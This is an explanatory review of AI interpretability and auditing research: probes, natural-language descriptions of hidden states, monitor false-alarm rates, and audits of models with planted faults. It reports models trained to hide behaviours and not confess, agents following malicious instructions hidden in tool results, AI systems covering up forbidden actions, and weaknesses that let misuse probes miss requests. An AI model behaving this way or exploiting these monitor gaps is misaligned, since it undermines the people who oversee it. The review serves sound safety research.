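The simplest tracing methods, known as lenses, produce a list of words. One of them, the Jacobian lens, applies a single linear map at each layer, which researchers obtain by averaging gradients over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar hidden states, fits a map to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, it was more reliable than the original at revealing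 the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning.

Other tools, such as activation oracles, give their results in sentences. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Their training requires questions with known answers, such as what text the other model was given, and they may not generalize to questions whose answers nobody can check.

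Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V receives a hidden state h and writes a description z. The reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. The loss is the average squared error:

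L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning that rewards descriptions leading to accurate reconstructions. The verbalizer initially produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state.

The measure of success is the share of variation in the hidden states that the reconstruction explains, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The initial summaries gave about 0.3–0.4, and full training raised this to 0.6–0.8.

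A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements are true. The loss does not require a description to be accurate or even readable, only useful to the reconstructor. The starting point is another reason for caution, since a good summary of the preceding text could help reconstruct a hidden state without revealing what the model was doing with that text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions against other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The descriptions were useful here because they led to a cause that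 people could inspect directly.

They also edited descriptions to see whether the output would change. Lindsey and colleagues had found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 at the same point also mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference Δ to the hidden state:

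h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The change in endings is still fairly good evidence that the model used something the description captured.

The same description also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false details usually fit the text's general theme. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes rather than relying on single statements.

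People can catch these errors by comparing the description with the prompt. They can't check claims about what the model suspected or intended this way, though a description would be most valuable for those claims. For such claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions changed as expected across situations. Suspicion of a test appeared in the descriptions more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. This supports using the tool to compare groups of cases, but it is weaker evidence about any single case.

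### From full accounts to narrower questions

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has been more tractable.

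Lindsey also gives reasons largely unrelated to the difficulty of the original goal. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were responding to. They can sometimes find out without a full description of the network, just as the researchers who traced the Russian replies to faulty training data did not need to know how the model produces Russian.

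Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring whether their methods help.

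## How far recovered structure can support an audit

Recovered structure can help an auditor decide where to look, but it is rarely conclusive on its own. Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when the fault it is meant to detect is rare. In experiments with planted faults, tools that read a model's internals helped investigators with some models and hindered them with others. For many questions, changing the input and running the model again gives a more reliable answer.

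### What an auditor may ask

Suppose a company uses software to sort customers' letters by urgency, and a customer complains that their letter got a low rating because of their poor English. An auditor might ask what the rating depended on, whether the system represents how fluent a writer is, and whether better English would have changed the rating.

In a pipeline, one stage might find names and dates, the next might assign a topic, and the last might rate urgency from the topic and dates alone. An auditor can read exactly what the last stage received. With an end-to-end model, the auditor has to recover similar intermediate information.

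| | Logged stage | Recovered structure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Everything the next stage received | Only what the method can detect |
| Errors | The stage may be wrong, but the record of its output is accurate | The model may be wrong, and so may the reading of it |
| Stability | The same record whoever reads it | Varies with the layer, head, probe or method |
| Effect of a correction | Later stages use the corrected value | The model may use another copy of the information |

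A pipeline has a clear advantage over an end-to-end model when an auditor wants to know what an output depended on. The auditor can use the pipeline's log to rule out anything the last stage never received, then find out which of the remaining inputs mattered by changing them and rerunning that stage. For an end-to-end model, attribution graphs can trace what an output depended on, but they work well for only a minority of prompts. Attention maps are a worse choice, especially if the developer has something to hide, because the developer can train the model so that its maps don't reveal some of the inputs it uses.

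The pipeline is less helpful for the second question. Its log has no entry for fluency, but the first stage might miss a misspelled date, so poor English could lower the rating without appearing in the record. An auditor who has letters labelled by fluency can use a probe to look for fluency in an end-to-end model, even though nobody planned for it. The probe would not show whether the model uses that information, so researchers turned to removal experiments such as amnesic probing.

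To answer the third question, the auditor can rewrite the letter in better English and run either system again, without access to the model's internals. The new letter might also differ in other ways, such as stating the customer's request more clearly, so the auditor should try several versions. This method doesn't work for properties that nobody can edit in the text, such as whether a model represented its input as a test. For those, an auditor may have to rely on internals.

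### When the fault is rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are faulty. A probe catches 95% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are right, or 16%. In general, if r is the share of decisions that are faulty, t the share of faults the probe catches, and f the share of sound decisions it wrongly flags, then

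share of flags that are right = r t / (r t + (1 − r) f)

When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate f matters much more than the detection rate t. If a probe caught every fault but had a 5% false-alarm rate, 17% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that figure to 91%, even if the probe caught only 95% of faults.

A company that automatically reversed every flagged decision would correct 95 faulty decisions but wrongly reverse 495 sound ones. The probe is still very useful for choosing cases for human review. Reviewing the 590 flagged decisions would find 95 faults, while reviewing 590 at random would find about six. The auditor should also check some of the unflagged decisions, in case the probe misses more faults than expected. A random sample of 500 unflagged decisions would probably contain no faults if the probe catches 95% of faults, but two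 or three if it catches only half.

These calculations assume one check per decision, but a monitor for an AI agent may have many chances to raise a false alarm during a single task (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Gao also tested probes that predicted whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in the results of a tool it had used. One probe scored an unsafe attempt higher than a safe one 92% of the time. Gao then set an alarm threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, each consisting of ten attempts at the same task. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. This can happen when a few safe attempts get very high scores, because the threshold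 has to be set above those scores. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt, so the result is only suggestive.

Thresholds can also fail on new data. Two of Gao's monitors had thresholds intended for a 10% false-alarm rate, but the actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, an auditor needs at least 59 independent safe cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. One of Gao's tests had only 23 safe cases, too few even for a 10% limit.

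### Probes in use

Some AI companies already use probes to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings guided the design of probes that the company has deployed in Gemini. The figures below are for the probe the researchers selected for further experiments, and come from test sets rather than live traffic.

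| Test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | wrongly flagged | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | wrongly flagged | 6.7% |
| Short harmful requests | missed | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | missed | 26.3% |
| Harmful requests rewritten as stories | missed | 42.5% |

Even at the 0.7% rate, most alarms would be false. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and the rest were ordinary coding requests, about 12% of the alarms from a probe with the first and third error rates would be correct.

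The probe's design strongly affected how many harmful requests it missed. A simple linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of harmful requests placed in very long prompts, because scores from the harmless text diluted the signal. The selected probe used the highest average score in any ten-token window and missed 3%. Someone who had tried only the simple probe could have concluded that the model's hidden states contained almost no sign of these requests.

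Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have found that probes work well as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues had a probe send its least certain 8% of cases to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* puts the share passed on at about 5.5%. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without acting on its results, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

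Some of the flags may have been right, so the 0.05% isn't quite a false-alarm rate. It also doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the system missed, which is much harder to measure because nobody has labelled the real traffic.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates close to those in the worked example. Its probe for Reflection AI's Beam model caught 93.1% of harmful passages and wrongly flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in a difficult test set. With the same threshold, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of traffic can therefore be off by a factor of about ten for another.

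The 93.1% is also less certain than it looks, because it measures agreement with another model on fairly clear cases. A language model labelled the passages, and Alfano and colleagues left out those it could not clearly classify. They also found that a probe trained on labels for whole sessions was better at recognizing sessions that contained harm, but worse at finding the harmful part. An auditor who needs to know which step went wrong should check that a probe's reported accuracy is for individual steps.

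A probe may also add little to what the model's behaviour already shows. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared internal harm detectors with the refusals of 15 open models. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Detectors that read the hidden state just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, and the refusals caught 32%. However, these detectors largely followed the model's decision to refuse, and part of the gain came from refusals that the researchers' list of stock phrases had missed. Such a detector will probably fail on harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer, which are the ones it is most important to catch.

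Readings taken at the end of the user's message were mostly independent of the refusal decision, but they became less reliable when Mishra and colleagues reworded the prompts. In every model, a classifier based on word frequencies ranked the prompts better than Latent Guard, an existing detector of this kind. An auditor should therefore compare any probe with a simple text classifier trained on the same examples.

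### Audits with a known answer

Researchers test whether internal tools help investigators by planting a fault in a model and seeing who can find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* notes as a weakness that the experiment's main internal tool largely served to search incriminating training data. A later audit that used text descriptions of hidden states succeeded without the training data.

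In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison with an AI investigator. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

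The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second model to write varied openings of ordinary text for the target to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without using any of the target's internals. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

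The benefit of internal tools depended on the model's training. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models trained on conversations and given the same training against confessing, the rate hardly changed (33.5% and 34.4%). With the stronger training against confessing, the investigator's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with internal tools than without them.

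Sometimes an internal tool clearly helped. One group of models was subtly biased against AI regulation, and the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into features, it succeeded in 8, after taking ideas for questions from features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two prompt-only tools.

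Internal tools could also mislead the investigator. One tool altered the hidden states to make the model more honest, and the model then often confessed to faults it didn't have. The investigator pursued these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests. Despite this good evidence, the investigator asked only general questions about coding and never guessed that the model cheated. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the evidence.

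A failed audit may also mean that the planted behaviour was weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B did. The screened models were presumably the benchmark's smaller Qwen versions, so the result doesn't directly undermine the success rates for Llama.

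### Whether the model explains itself

Tools that inspect a model's internals may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this by controlling the explanations models gave for their decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to give the true rule as their reason, some a false one, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

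| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

A true stated reason helped more than any internal tool. When the stated reason was false or missing, gradients and the related method of relevance patching raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. Circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit.

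Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools were measuring. Scores from gradients and relevance patching depended mainly on whether a fact was part of the model's rule, whereas most other scores depended on which fact it was. One of these other tools might give "colour" a high score because colour appears in the description of the car, even if the model ignores it. Relevance patching also helped much more with identifying the relevant facts than its gain in accuracy suggests. In models without explanations, it raised the F1 score for identifying these facts from 61.6% to 78.4%, but the investigator still had to work out the rule's exact thresholds.

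The task was simpler than most real audits because the investigator had a list of every fact that could matter. Even so, accuracy on rules that used four facts was only 57–61%, whichever tool the investigator had.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the benefit also depends on the fault. All three of its internal tools helped an investigator find planted racial biases in medical models, but one of them made age biases harder to find.

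### Faults that nobody planted

Testing on planted behaviours may make tools that read a model's hidden states look better than they are. If someone has trained a model to keep a particular word secret, that word may show up in its hidden states during unrelated conversations, where it stands out. The cause of an ordinary mistake is more likely to be something in the prompt, which is expected to show up in the hidden states anyway.

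*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied mistakes and other odd behaviours that arose naturally. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It answered that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. To test whether the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, an AI investigator changed them to "a" and "b". The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers before the change and in 1 of 30 after it.

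That experiment answered the question using only the prompt, and a full investigation like this cost about $1–2. The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test tools that interpret a model's internal activations. They showed Claude, GPT and Gemini models a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked them to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural-language descriptions of hidden states and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve the predictions of any of these models.

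The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that affected it, but hardly ever connected them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor who saw the prompt text and the behaviour in the same output could easily assume that one had caused the other.

Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published successes of natural-language descriptions, including one in which an early Claude model answered English prompts in Russian. Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case when told only how the model had behaved. This weakens the argument that these descriptions are valuable mainly because they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of.

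The experiment did not allow the tools to change anything inside the model, because that would come close to running the test. The results are therefore not evidence against interventions such as the swap of Texas for California. They also cover only behaviours that a change to the prompt can explain. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current internal methods are good enough for the important failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

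### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires much less detail than a pipeline's record would provide. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also make the systems transparent enough for those organisations to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

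None of these rules requires a record of hidden states or intermediate steps, so an end-to-end model can comply without one. As passed, the Act would apply most of the duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the logging and transparency duties until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

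### Building the readable stage in

Instead of recovering structure afterwards, developers can train a model to pass its predictions through a readable stage. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that ordinary training gives a model no reason to develop structure that people can read. They set two conditions for a faithful explanation:

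- **Agreement:** the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the part it describes.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for that kind of change.

Gradients often fail the first condition, and blanking out a word often fails the second.

Madsen and colleagues built an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to meet both conditions. It learns by restoring missing words, so a gap in the text is familiar to it. Just before the output, its hidden state passes through a layer of labelled concepts, and the score for a possible next word y is a simple sum:

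ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts don't account for. Suppose the score for "Austin" is 3.5, with 2.0 from "Texas", 1.2 from "capital cities" and 0.3 from the remainder. Removing "Texas" at this layer lowers the score by exactly 2.0, an effect that a graph from an ordinary model can only estimate.

The approach needs a lot of labelled text. Madsen and colleagues compiled more than 33,000 concepts and used an automatic labeller to annotate over a trillion tokens. The concept layer holds only 4% of the parameters in their model, Steerling-8B. The model scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects both the concept layer and less training. Their experiments with smaller models give a better measure of the concepts' effect.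 Adding concepts lowered performance slightly, and the drop did not grow as they increased the computing power. Nobody knows yet whether this holds for models as large as today's leading ones.

The readable layer is much like the last stage of a pipeline. It records which concepts contributed to a word, but not how the rest of the network arrived at those concepts. The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The arithmetic would still be exact, but an auditor looking for gender bias would see only the "sports" label.

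For the customer's letter, an auditor could switch off a concept for poor English and see whether the rating changed. This would work only if the model had such a concept and neither another concept nor the unexplained remainder carried the same information.
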